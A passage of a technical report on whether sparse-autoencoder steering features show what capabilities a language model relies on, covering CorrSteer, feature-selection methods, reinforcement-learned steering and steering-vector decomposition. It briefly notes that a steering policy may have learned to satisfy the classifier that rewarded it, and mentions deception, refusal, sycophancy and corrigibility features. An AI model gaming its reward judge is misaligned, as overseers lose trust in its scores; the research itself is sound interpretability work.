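# Whether the features used to steer a language model show which capabilities it relies on

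## What is a steering feature, and what would it mean for a model to rely on it?

A steering feature is a direction in a language model's internal activations that researchers amplify, while the model runs, to change what it writes. The practice comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Researchers train a small auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the model's activations into thousands or millions of features. Many features have a recognisable subject, such as a famous bridge or an error in computer code, and amplifying one often changes the output to fit that subject. Sometimes it also raises a benchmark score. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) raised several scores this way and described the chosen features as "revealing the underlying capabilities that drive performance".

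That inference uses what happens when somebody adds a feature to draw a conclusion about what the model does when nobody interferes. Judging it requires knowing what a feature is and what steering changes.

### From the residual stream to a dictionary of features

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. It is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer deletes it, so an edit at a middle layer can affect every layer after it. The individual numbers in the vector have no special status,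 because one could rotate the whole vector space, adjust the layers to match, and get the same behaviour. This is why researchers look for directions in the space instead of reading single entries.

The space seems to have more directions worth finding than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) called this packing of extra features into a limited space superposition, and showed that small networks learn to do it when each feature is rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one number. The network writes +1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. If both are present, they cancel to 0, which is misread as neither being present. But if each is independently present 1% of the time, this happens on about one input in 10,000,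 so sharing the number causes very few errors.

Features in a crowded space interfere with one another. Shi and colleagues also place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Pushing the vector one unit along the first direction lowers the reading along each of the other two by half a unit. Steering along one direction in a crowded space therefore also changes the readings along neighbouring directions.

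An SAE is an attempt to unpack the superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes one number per feature:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction along which the SAE reads feature $i$, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, plus a constant $b_0$:

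$$\hat{x} = b_0 + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature activity, weighted by $\lambda$, which pushes the SAE to represent each token's activation with few features. Some later SAEs instead penalise the number of active features, and use a variant of ReLU that outputs zero until the input passes a learned threshold. Neither term in the loss depends on the text the model goes on to write. The SAE therefore learns directions that describe activations well, but the model's later layers may or may not use a given direction.

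Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. In every SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The SAEs therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, and some of the model's computation may depend on the part they missed.

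### Labels, and the act of steering

The features in a trained dictionary have no names, so researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and have someone describe what they share. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that a language model can write these descriptions. For four features with simple labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the label for roughly a thousand activations per feature. The text matched well where the activation was strong and less well where it was weak. They found it harder to check whether a feature fires reliably on texts that fit its label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead match features to the tags that users put on posts at the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

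With either method, the label summarises *when* a feature is active. It is a guess, sometimes a very good one, about what the feature does to the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) explicitly makes this distinction, stating that evidence about what a feature appears to represent does not show how a change to it spreads through the rest of the model.

Steering makes such a change. In the notation of *Look Before You Steer* (2026), with $h$ for the residual stream at the chosen layer,

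$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the coefficient. A close relative is clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed value $\alpha$ whatever it was before, and leaves alone the part of the activation that the SAE cannot reconstruct. Written out, clamping comes to $h' = h + (\alpha - f_i(h))\,d_i$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero in that expression subtracts the feature's contribution and gives the simplest form of ablation. Adding and removing are thus the same kind of edit, and differ in sign and in size.

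The effect of steering depends heavily on the size of the coefficient. Cho and colleagues take the coefficient from the feature's average activation on examples that the model gets right. Templeton and colleagues clamped their Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, after which the model began to identify itself as the bridge. According to *Look Before You Steer*, a feature with many near neighbours in the dictionary can make a model refuse at a much smaller coefficient than an isolated feature needs.

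### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a feature has the label "arithmetic" and somebody reports that it matters for a mathematics benchmark. The report could mean any of four things:

1. The feature's activity predicts success: it tends to be stronger on questions the model gets right.
2. Adding the feature raises success.
3. Removing the feature lowers success.
4. The label names what the feature does.

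Prediction is the easiest to establish and the easiest to overinterpret. A feature that responds to short, simple questions will predict success on most tests because short questions are often easy, but it may contribute nothing to the answers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a position paper, sorts interpretability claims by the kind of evidence they need (association, intervention or counterfactual comparison) and finds that researchers often describe associations in causal language.

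Adding a feature shows that the output responds to the edit. What else it shows depends on the coefficient. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested a published feature of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model that is active on names the model does not recognise. The published form of steering raised the share of questions about unknown names that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature near the top of its natural range, at the name itself, changed that share by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the error. Raising it at the same place to the level that published steering reaches, which is beyond anything in the unedited runs, increased the share by 12 points. Che and Li therefore separate two claims that people usually draw from steering. *Control* means that some edit along the direction changes the behaviour, and *sufficiency* means that the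 feature's natural values are enough to produce it.

Removing a feature tests whether it is *necessary* for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows why necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If a model needs two components together, removing either one breaks the behaviour, but supplying only one does not restore it. When either component is enough by itself, supplying one restores the behaviour, and removing only one leaves it intact.

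Che and Li found something like both patterns. Without using an SAE, they took directions that separate known from unknown names and swapped the directions' natural values between matched questions. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name reproduced 89% of the natural difference in declining to answer. The opposite swap removed only 7% of that difference. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 27% and 61%. They caution that other components may compensate for an edit at a single token, so the 7% could understate how much Llama uses the direction.

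In the rest of this report, a model *relies* on a feature for a task if the feature is active when the model does the task in normal operation and the model's success depends on it. The first condition excludes features that are active only when a researcher switches them on. The second concerns what would happen without the feature, so it requires some version of the removal claim to be true. Steering can't establish that claim because it doesn't remove the feature.

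Removing the feature must also leave the model otherwise close to its normal state. Otherwise, the drop in score may only reflect damage to the model. Heimersheim and Nanda regard replacing an activation with its average as slightly more principled than setting it to zero, because zero has no special meaning for most components. SAE features are a partial exception because a rarely active feature is usually zero. But zero is unusual for a feature that is active throughout a benchmark, so it is safer to replace its value with one from a similar question.

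A model that relies on a feature relies on the capability named in its label only if the label correctly describes what the feature contributes to the task. As Shi and colleagues put it, a network need not use a feature that people can describe well, and it can also use one that people have described wrongly.

### Three invented features

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly on a multiple-choice test, and researchers examine features A, B and C.

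Feature A is active on nearly every question, and more strongly on those the model gets right. Removing it lowers the score to 50%. Adding more of it doesn't change the score, because later layers already receive as much of it as they can use.

Feature B is never active on this test, so its activity cannot correlate with anything, and removing it changes nothing. But adding it raises the score to 63%.

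Feature C is active and the model uses it. When researchers remove C, a backup feature D, normally inactive, becomes active and performs the same function, so the score stays at 60%. If they hold D at zero, its normal value, and then remove C, the score falls to 52%.

| Feature | Predicts success? | Score change when added | Score change when removed | Score change when removed with D held at zero |
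|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| B | no | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | yes | 0 | 0 | −8 |

Ranking features by how much steering helps would find only B, the one feature here that the model does not rely on. Ranking by correlation would find A and C, along with any feature that merely correlates with easy questions. A plain removal test would find A but miss C.

Researchers can also test whether the model uses C by first blocking the information that both C and D need in an earlier layer, which lowers the score to 52%. They then restore C's usual value. If the score returns to 60%, the model was using C to earn the lost points. Che and Li call this test downstream rescue. They count either a removal effect or a rescue effect as evidence that the model uses a feature, and do not take the absence of one of them as proof that it doesn't. Backups of this kind occur in real models, so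 finding no effect from removing one feature is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it than it seems.

In normal operation, the invented model's answers come from a computation that goes through C. The model does fine without C, so in one sense it does not depend on C, but the question is which computation normally produces the answers. That is why D is held at its normal value.

### Capability, tendency and output format

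Nothing so far explains how B could gain 3 points without the model relying on it. The most likely explanations involve what a benchmark score measures.

A *capability* is what a model can do under suitable conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes having a competence from showing it in a performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a *tendency*, or propensity, as what a system is inclined to do. Templeton and colleagues apply a similar distinction to their deception features, noting that a model can represent lies, or be able to lie, without lying to anyone.

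Both affect scores, in different ways. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in test theory for the probability of a right answer,

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the test-taker, $b$ the difficulty of the question, $a$ how sharply the odds change between them, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For tendencies they replace the single threshold with a band that has a lower and an upper limit, since too little and too much can both hurt. One of their examples offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model takes the long shot and an over-cautious one takes the $10, and both may be perfectly able to multiply. In their experiments, estimates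 of capability and tendency together predicted performance better than either did alone.

The third ingredient is *output format*. Suppose the model in the invented test can work out 680 of the 1,000 answers. On 50 of these it gives no definite answer, which is a tendency. On another 30 it writes the correct answer as a sentence, but the scoring program accepts only a letter, so the model scores 600. If feature B makes the model answer with only a letter, those 30 answers count and the score rises from 60% to 63%, although the number of answers the model can work out is still 680.

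Constrained decoding, which allows the model to output only valid options, would recover the same 30 answers without any steering. If B's gain disappears when both the steered and unsteered models are constrained this way, the gain came from formatting. This is plausible because Cho and colleagues report "structured output features" among those their method selected for multiple-choice tests.

The same check applies to A. The model relies on A for 100 of its correct answers, but the label "arithmetic" could still be wrong. Perhaps A carries the information that the answer should be a letter, and without it the model writes correct prose that scores zero. Constrained decoding would then restore most of the 100 correct answers. The removal result would still hold, but the claim that "the model relies on its arithmetic" would be false.

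### What a steering success is evidence for

There are two positions on how much a steering result shows about the unedited model. The more confident one is that successful steering is evidence that the model relies on the feature in the way its label suggests, provided the label explains the effect. Templeton and colleagues call their results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses its features. Jørgensen and Hansen also treat successful steering as confirmation of a label.

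Steering can provide evidence that a feature's label is right. Templeton and colleagues wrote their labels by looking only at texts where a feature was active, then steered in contexts where it was inactive. The effects matched what the labels would lead one to expect, which would be unlikely if the labels were wrong. For their best cases, they also have evidence from the model running without steering. One feature is active on functions that add numbers, and it was among the ten features with the strongest estimated contribution when the model worked out the output of code containing such a function. Clamping this feature on during code that multiplies 1 by 2 made the model answer 3, the sum of the two numbers.

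Sceptics argue that steering shows only that researchers can change a model's output. Che and Li write that studies that validate an interpretation by steering test "control, not sufficiency or use". A large enough intervention may act through later computations that the feature's natural variation never engages. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, add that the standard protocol tries one feature at one typical strength, and that testing other strengths, combinations of features and random directions can change the feature's label. But in their own random-direction control, suppressing certain features together severely damaged performance on unrelated tasks, while random edits of the same size did not, so size alone does not always explain the effects of steering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep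 learning, takes an intermediate position, that steering suggests "sufficiency in a context" and ablation suggests necessity.

Even Che and Li do not claim that features fail in general. A refusal direction they included to check their method raised refusals by 29 points when set to a natural value. A set of 147 SAE features for subject–verb agreement in a very small model did better still. Swapping the features' natural values between singular and plural sentences, in either direction, accounted for about 95% of the difference between the two.

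If steering success is good evidence of reliance, most features that raise a score should behave like A when removed, or like C once researchers have dealt with the backup. If the sceptical view is right, a fair number of them should behave like B.

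## How are features chosen for steering a task?

The SAE for one layer of a small model can have 16,000 features, and a model has dozens of layers, so researchers don't try every feature on every benchmark. Instead, they rank the features by a score that takes little compute and steer with those at the top. The score partly determines whether the selected features tend to resemble feature A, which the invented model uses, or feature B, which it doesn't.

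### CorrSteer, step by step

Cho and colleagues rank features by how well each feature's activity predicts a correct answer. They developed their method, CorrSteer, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, for which other groups have published SAEs for every layer.

The unsteered model first answers up to 4,000 training questions. While it writes, the SAE at each layer reads the residual stream at the generated tokens. Cho and colleagues ignore the tokens of the question, because activations there reflect how the model processes its input, and they want to change its output. An answer can run to hundreds of tokens, so they keep only each feature's highest activation in the answer (max-pooling):

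$$z_{i,j} = \max_t f_i(x_{j,t})$$

Here $x_{j,t}$ is the residual stream at generated token $t$ of answer $j$. The score $y_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, the answer is a single letter, so no pooling is needed. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, an answer counts as right if a small classifier labels it a refusal.

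The ranking score is the Pearson correlation between a feature's pooled activation and correctness, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

The coefficient is the feature's average pooled activation over the $n_+$ right answers:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{j:\,y_j=1} z_{i,j}$$

On test questions, the program adds the directions of the chosen features $F$ to the residual stream, each at its own layer, from the last token of the prompt onwards:

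$$x_t' = x_t + \sum_{i \in F} c_i\, d_i$$

The added vector is the same for every question and every generated token.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model gives six answers, three of them right. In the first right answer, a feature has activations of 0, 6, 1 and 0 on the four tokens, so its pooled activation is 6. In the other two right answers it is 4 and 2, and in the three wrong ones it is 3, 0 and 3. The overall mean is 3. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 20 for the activations and to 1.5 for correctness, and the products of the two deviations add up to 3. Therefore

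$$r = \frac{3}{\sqrt{20 \times 1.5}} \approx 0.55, \qquad c = \frac{6+4+2}{3} = 4$$

When $y$ can only be 0 or 1, the correlation $r$ is a rescaled difference between two averages. The feature averages 4 on right answers and 2 on wrong ones, and $r$ measures that gap relative to the feature's overall spread.

CorrSteer has three variants. CorrSteer-S uses only the single feature with the highest correlation in any layer. CorrSteer-A uses the best feature of each layer, 25 in all for Gemma because the method skips the first layer. CorrSteer-P starts from that set and keeps a feature only if steering with it alone beats the unsteered model on a separate validation set:

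$$F_P = \{\, i \in F_A : \mathrm{Acc}_{val}(\{i\}) > \mathrm{Acc}_{val}(\varnothing) \,\}$$

All three use only features with a positive correlation. Cho and colleagues also tried subtracting the directions of negatively correlated features in every layer, and accuracy on one bias test fell from 75% to 12%. They attribute such losses to noise. A more specific guess is that an SAE feature's value cannot be negative, so subtracting its direction where the feature is inactive produces activations that the model never has in normal operation.

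To measure collateral damage, they define the side-effect ratio. If steering turns $n_-$ right answers wrong and $n_+'$ wrong answers right, then

$$\mathrm{SER} = \frac{n_-}{n_- + n_+'}$$

The counts exclude answers that move from one wrong option to another. When $N$ answers switch between right and wrong, the net gain is $N(1 - 2\,\mathrm{SER})$, so steering breaks more answers than it repairs when the SER is above one half. On MMLU, CorrSteer-A repaired 697 answers and broke 182 on average, for an SER of 0.21 and a net gain of 515. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, repaired 1,616 and broke 1,108, for an SER of 0.41 and a net gain of 508. The net gains were almost the same, but fine-tuning switched about three times as many answers.

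A low ratio shows that the intervention did little harm on that test, but not what the feature contributed. On the ambiguous half of BBQ, a set of questions that probe for social stereotypes, CorrSteer-P repaired 1,589 answers and broke none. These questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right choice is always the option that says there isn't enough information. A feature that only made the model choose this option more often would also break nothing, but it would be changing a tendency rather than a capability.

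### Where the procedure can go wrong

On longer answers, a feature can correlate with the outcome because it is an effect of the model's decision rather than a cause. Once a model has started to write a refusal, features for the wording of refusals become active, and they will predict the "refused" verdict very well even if they had no part in the decision. The features that CorrSteer selected for Gemma on HarmBench have correlations of about 0.69 to 0.78. Their labels include first-person pronouns, forms of the verb "to be" and "negative sentiments or refusals", which roughly fit a sentence such as "I am not able to help". Adding such features may still cause refusals, because a model that has begun a refusal tends to finish it.

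Chance correlations are a smaller worry. If 16,384 unrelated features in one layer varied independently, the highest correlation would be around 0.37 on the 108 HarmBench training prompts and around 0.06 on 4,000 MMLU questions. The features selected for MMLU have correlations of about 0.12 to 0.40, so they do track something, though it could be how easy the question is.

One problem with the coefficient is that it depends on a feature's overall level, which correlation ignores. Adding 40 to all six activations in the worked example leaves the correlation at 0.55 but raises the coefficient from 4 to 44. The natural difference between right and wrong answers is still only 2 units, so steering now adds 22 times that difference. Because steering adds to the existing activation, a feature that would already have been at its usual level for success ends up at about twice that level.

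Cho and colleagues report features that are active on close to 100% of HarmBench samples, and they take this as a sign that the features are closely tied to the task. But a feature that is active on nearly every sample is active both when the model refuses and when it complies. Adding the feature's average activation for right answers then doubles it, which tests the model in a state it doesn't normally reach when giving either kind of answer. Clamping the feature to that average would avoid the doubling.

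Max-pooling makes steering stronger still, because the coefficient is the average of each answer's *peak* activation but is applied at every token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with long worked answers, Cho and colleagues found the resulting coefficients too large for stable steering and switched to the mean activation. On HarmBench, mean-pooling failed, with a refusal rate of 0%, against 45% without steering and 67.5% with max-pooling. They explain that averaging dilutes features that are active on only a few tokens. Dilution by itself should bring the rate back towards 45%, so mean-pooling probably also selected different features, which lowered the refusal rate.

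CorrSteer-A also adds each layer's direction on top of those from earlier layers, although it sets the coefficients using runs without any steering. If several layers add similar directions, the total can far exceed anything in those runs. Cho and colleagues propose making the directions more independent as a future improvement. There may be little room to increase the coefficients. In one run on HarmBench, doubling them all reduced refusals from 60% to 7.5%, which Cho and colleagues describe as model collapse.

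CorrSteer-P is meant to remove features that correlate with success without causing it. For HarmBench, validation uses only 3% of the data, which is about 12 prompts, given that the 280 test prompts make up 70%. A feature can pass by producing a single extra refusal. Suppose a useless feature has a one-in-ten chance of switching each answer, as often for better as for worse. It would beat the unsteered model about 30% of the time, so around 7 out of 25 useless features would pass. On Llama, validation can hardly ever reject a feature for reducing refusals. The unsteered model refuses fewer than 1% of HarmBench requests, so it probably refuses none of the 12, and no feature can lower that number. Of Llama's 31 candidate features, 27 passed.

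Even with a large validation set, testing each feature alone would not show how the features work together. If ten features all make the model answer in the right format, each will pass, even though one would be enough. Two features that help only in combination will both fail. Removing one feature at a time from the full set would show what each adds to the others.

CorrSteer has one advantage over a search for whatever steers best, because it cannot select a feature like B, which is never active on the task. Every feature it selects is active in normal operation on at least some of the training questions, which is the first condition for reliance. Cho and colleagues write that "intervention establishes causal relevance", and a successful run of CorrSteer-S, or of CorrSteer-P with enough validation data, shows that adding a feature helps. A successful run of CorrSteer-A shows only that adding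 the whole set of features helps. None of the variants tests the second condition for reliance.

### Contrasts, information and sensitivity

Most other methods compare two prepared sets of texts, such as toxic and polite sentences. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) describes several ways to rank features by how much they differ between the sets. The simplest, Diffmean, selects the features whose average activation differs most. SAIF selects those that differ most in how often they are active, and STA requires a large difference in both. The steering vector then adds the selected features that are stronger in the desired texts and subtracts the others, each weighted by its average activation.

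CorrSteer's correlation is a rescaled difference in averages, so the mathematics is nearly the same, but the data differ in an important way. CorrSteer compares the model's own successes with its own failures, whereas these methods usually compare texts chosen to illustrate a behaviour. A feature ranks highly if it distinguishes the texts. Toxic and polite sentences also differ in topic, length and punctuation, and the ranking alone cannot separate those differences from toxicity.

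SPARE, a method first built to control whether a model answers from its memory or from a document in the prompt, ranks features by mutual information. This is the amount by which knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z,y} p(z,y)\,\log \frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information detects relationships that correlation misses. Suppose a feature is at level 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and the model is right only when it is at level 1. The correlation is zero, yet the feature's level determines the outcome, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits, the highest value possible here. But the score has no sign, so researchers cannot tell from it whether to raise or lower the feature. In this example, adding one unit in every case would correct the model's answers at level 0 but make its answers at level 1 wrong.

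Like correlation, mutual information measures only prediction. Cho and colleagues adapted SPARE to generated tokens and report that correlation outperforms it. But on MMLU, CorrSteer-A scored 55.48% and SPARE scored 54.97%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs, and SPARE did better on the ambiguous BBQ questions. Steering results this close are no reason to prefer one method's list of features as the account of what the model uses.

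DSG relies on Fisher information, whose standard form for a single feature is the average squared slope of the model's log-probability:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial f_i}\right)^2\right]$$

A high value means that a small change in the feature, starting from its natural level, would noticeably change the output. This is closer to measuring reliance, because it concerns the model's computation at its normal settings. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output, have the same focus. However, squaring the slope again discards the sign, and the slope at one point may be a poor guide to the effect of a large edit. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, an adapted DSG raised the MMLU score only from 52.21% to 52.81%. A method can steer poorly and still find features the model uses, such as feature A in the invented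 example.

### Looking next to the winners

Liu and colleagues question whether the features at the top of any such ranking are the best ones for steering. When they increased the number of selected features from 100 to 1,500 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, steering success rose at first and then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from the next 100. Some of the 32 random draws steered better than the actual top 100. Picking the best of 32 draws makes the random sets look slightly better than they are, but the result still suggests that the order of the features in this range has little to do with how well they steer.

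They attribute this to *feature splitting*, the tendency of an SAE to divide one concept among several similar features. One of these features may be strongly active on the sample texts and rank near the top, while another with a similar effect ranks low. Neighbour-integrated selection tries to recover the low-ranked ones. It takes core features in order from the existing ranking and, with each one, adds the features whose directions are most similar to it, until it has the planned number of features. These neighbours must come from a larger pool of reasonably high-ranked candidates. Each neighbour's coefficient is multiplied by its similarity to the closest core feature, so less similar neighbours have a weaker effect.

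The gains are fairly consistent and mostly small. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, the change improved 11 of 12 method and task combinations, by between 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points. The biggest improvement on the smaller models was for Diffmean on Llama 2, where success at making text less toxic rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the neighbours with random features from the pool, the same measure on Gemma 2 2B fell by 2 to 6 points, so similarity helps to find useful features.

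The labels of these neighbours fit the feature-splitting explanation less well. For the toxicity task, a core feature labelled as strong frustration or anger had a neighbour labelled "profanity and strong negative emotions", with a cosine similarity of 0.20 between their directions. A core feature about differing values in relationships had a much closer neighbour, with a similarity of 0.44, but that neighbour's label concerns programming errors. Liu and colleagues calculate that similarities above 0.24 are very unlikely to arise by chance in this space. Most of the neighbours whose labels make sense have similarities below 0.24, while some whose labels don't are far above it.

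If several sets of features steer a task about equally well, success with one set cannot show that the model relies on those particular features. At most, it supports a claim about what the sets have in common. To test reliance by removing features, researchers would have to remove whole groups of similar ones, because any that remained could substitute for those removed.

### Learning which feature to add at each token

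All of these methods add the same vector throughout the answer. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), who also wrote CorrSteer, let the choice vary from token to token. They concede that simpler methods can match or beat the new one in accuracy with less computation, but theirs logs every intervention, and they say this log will "expose which features drive task behavior".

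A small network, the *policy*, reads the residual stream at one layer and gives each of about 16,000 features a probability. In training, the program draws a feature from these probabilities; in testing, it takes the most probable one. It adds that feature's direction with a fixed coefficient, the model writes the next token, and the process repeats. The finished answer earns a reward, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong on most tasks. A second network, the *critic*, predicts the reward $V(x_t)$ from the same activations. The difference $A_t = R - V(x_t)$ indicates whether things went better than expected, and training makes choices with a positive $A_t$ more probable. The training objective, known as proximal policy optimisation, limits the size of each step:

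$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the chosen feature divided by the old one.

At the start of each answer, a mask limits the policy to a small set of features, such as those that are frequently active. Any feature that becomes active on its own at some token joins the set for the rest of that answer. This loosely ties the policy's choices to features that the model activates without steering, although a feature may be inactive at the token where the policy adds it.

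Cho and colleagues report these results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Layer | Unsteered (%) | Steered (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 24 | 52.06 | 55.37 | +3.31 |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version with ten options | 25 | 30.30 | 30.49 | +0.19 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | stereotypes, answer unknowable | 5 | 60.17 | 65.86 | +5.69 |
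| BBQ, disambiguated | stereotypes, answer given in the text | 5 | 84.38 | 84.85 | +0.47 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 8 | 3.78 | 4.00 | +0.22 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 20 | 54.62 | 55.65 | +1.03 |
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | 21 | 41.46 | 49.12 | +7.66 |
| XSTest | telling harmless requests from harmful ones | 12 | 86.35 | 87.62 | +1.27 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, most gains were about one point or less. The refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 0.7% to 6.1%, and the XSTest score fell by 1.9 points.

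Cho and colleagues' own checks account for much of the two gains that look most substantial, in safety and knowledge. On MMLU, the unsteered Gemma often produced an asterisk or a blank instead of a letter. In a single run, constrained decoding alone raised its score from 51.5% to 55.19%, and the steered model reached 55.55%, so format explains about nine-tenths of that gain. Cho and colleagues treat the remaining 0.36 points as confirmation that the learned features also contribute, but one run is weak evidence for that.

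On HarmBench, adding whichever feature was most active at each token gave 48.03%, a point below the learned policy, and even random features gave 45.35%. The unsteered rate varied by 9 points between runs, more than the whole gain. The classifier that judged the test answers also supplied the training rewards, and the authors acknowledge that the policy may partly have learned to satisfy it. The evidence for learned selection is stronger on ambiguous BBQ, where random and most-active features did not help at all, so the choice of feature clearly made a difference.

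When Cho and colleagues set the coefficient to the feature's natural activation at each token, the HarmBench refusal rate was 41.79%, almost the same as without steering, and the GSM8K score fell to 40.33%, far below the unsteered score. They attribute this to a mismatch, because the policy had learned to choose features for a fixed strength. This is plausible, and a policy trained at natural strength might do better. So far, though, the gains depend on an artificial strength, so they are evidence only of control, in Che and Li's terms, and don't show that the model relies on these features.

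### What the intervention logs record

Each entry in a log gives the chosen feature, the layer and the critic's estimate for one token. Cho and colleagues use the logs to measure how varied the choices are, and find an entropy equivalent to about 19 equally used features on HarmBench and about 800 on GSM8K. They also compute an impact score, the share of a feature's uses in which the outcome changed for better or worse, which averaged 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.36 on XSTest. They infer that refusal depends on a few powerful features and that mathematics draws on many. The measurements do establish that the policy steers the two tasks this way. GSM8K answers are also far longer than the 32 tokens allowed on HarmBench, which gives the policy more chances to vary its choice.

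*Branch points* are places where the same beginning leads to a right or a wrong answer depending on the feature added. Cho and colleagues present eight from GSM8K, comparing policies trained at layer 10 and layer 20. In three the layer-10 feature led to the right answer, and in five the layer-20 feature did. The feature labels are a poor fit for the progression they see from surface patterns to abstract meaning. Adding a feature labelled "emotional relationships", for example, led to a correct calculation of distance from speed. In the GSM8K logs, a feature for the word "vice" appeared in 11 answers that steering repaired and 4 that it broke, while one labelled "mathematical expressions or equations" appeared in 1 repaired answer and 10 broken ones. Cho and colleagues conclude that labels have "limited predictive value", although elsewhere in the paper they say that the selections track the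 meaning of the task.

These tallies also cannot isolate the effect of one feature. The policy adds a single feature per token, but a GSM8K answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and all the choices in it share one reward. Measuring the effect of one choice would require repeating the answer with only that choice changed, but the branch comparisons change the layer along with the feature.

The logs are also used, in a third way, to apply a policy from one task to another. The MMLU policy lowered the GSM8K score by 10.3 points, while the GSM8K policy left MMLU almost unchanged. Cho and colleagues argue that dataset-specific shortcuts would have done damage in both directions, but there is little reason to expect that. If the MMLU policy favours single-letter answers, it would do badly on mathematics problems that need several lines of working, and the GSM8K policy need not have a tendency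 that lowers MMLU scores. The baselines in this comparison are also inconsistent. The HarmBench policy is reported to improve XSTest by 1.27 points, but the score it reaches, 86.35%, is the same as the unsteered score in the main results.

Cho and colleagues made one successful prediction from the logs. They judged from the critic's estimates that the policy's choices were limiting performance on HarmBench, while the critic was limiting it on MMLU and XSTest. They predicted that a wider choice of features would help only on HarmBench. It raised the HarmBench score by 4.2 points, improving it in all three runs, and lowered the average on the other two benchmarks. The logs are therefore useful for debugging the steering system, but they record what the policy added, which may differ from what Gemma uses without the policy.

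### Taking a steering vector apart

The opposite route starts from a steering vector that already works and looks for the features in it. A common recipe for such a vector, contrastive activation addition, needs no SAE. Researchers attach two different answers to each of many questions, one that shows a behaviour ($y_+$) and one that doesn't ($y_-$), and average the differences in activation:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big[\,a(x, y_+) - a(x, y_-)\,\big]$$

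Although $v$ lies in the same space as the activations, feeding it to the SAE's encoder to find out what it contains can give an almost meaningless result. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) demonstrates this. Its main example is a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, built from 290 pairs of answers at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The encoder's two strongest features for this vector had activations of 95.0 and 36.3. For a vector of all zeros, the same two features were the strongest, at 89.1 and 35.9, and four of the top five were the same. Those two features were also the strongest for six other behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

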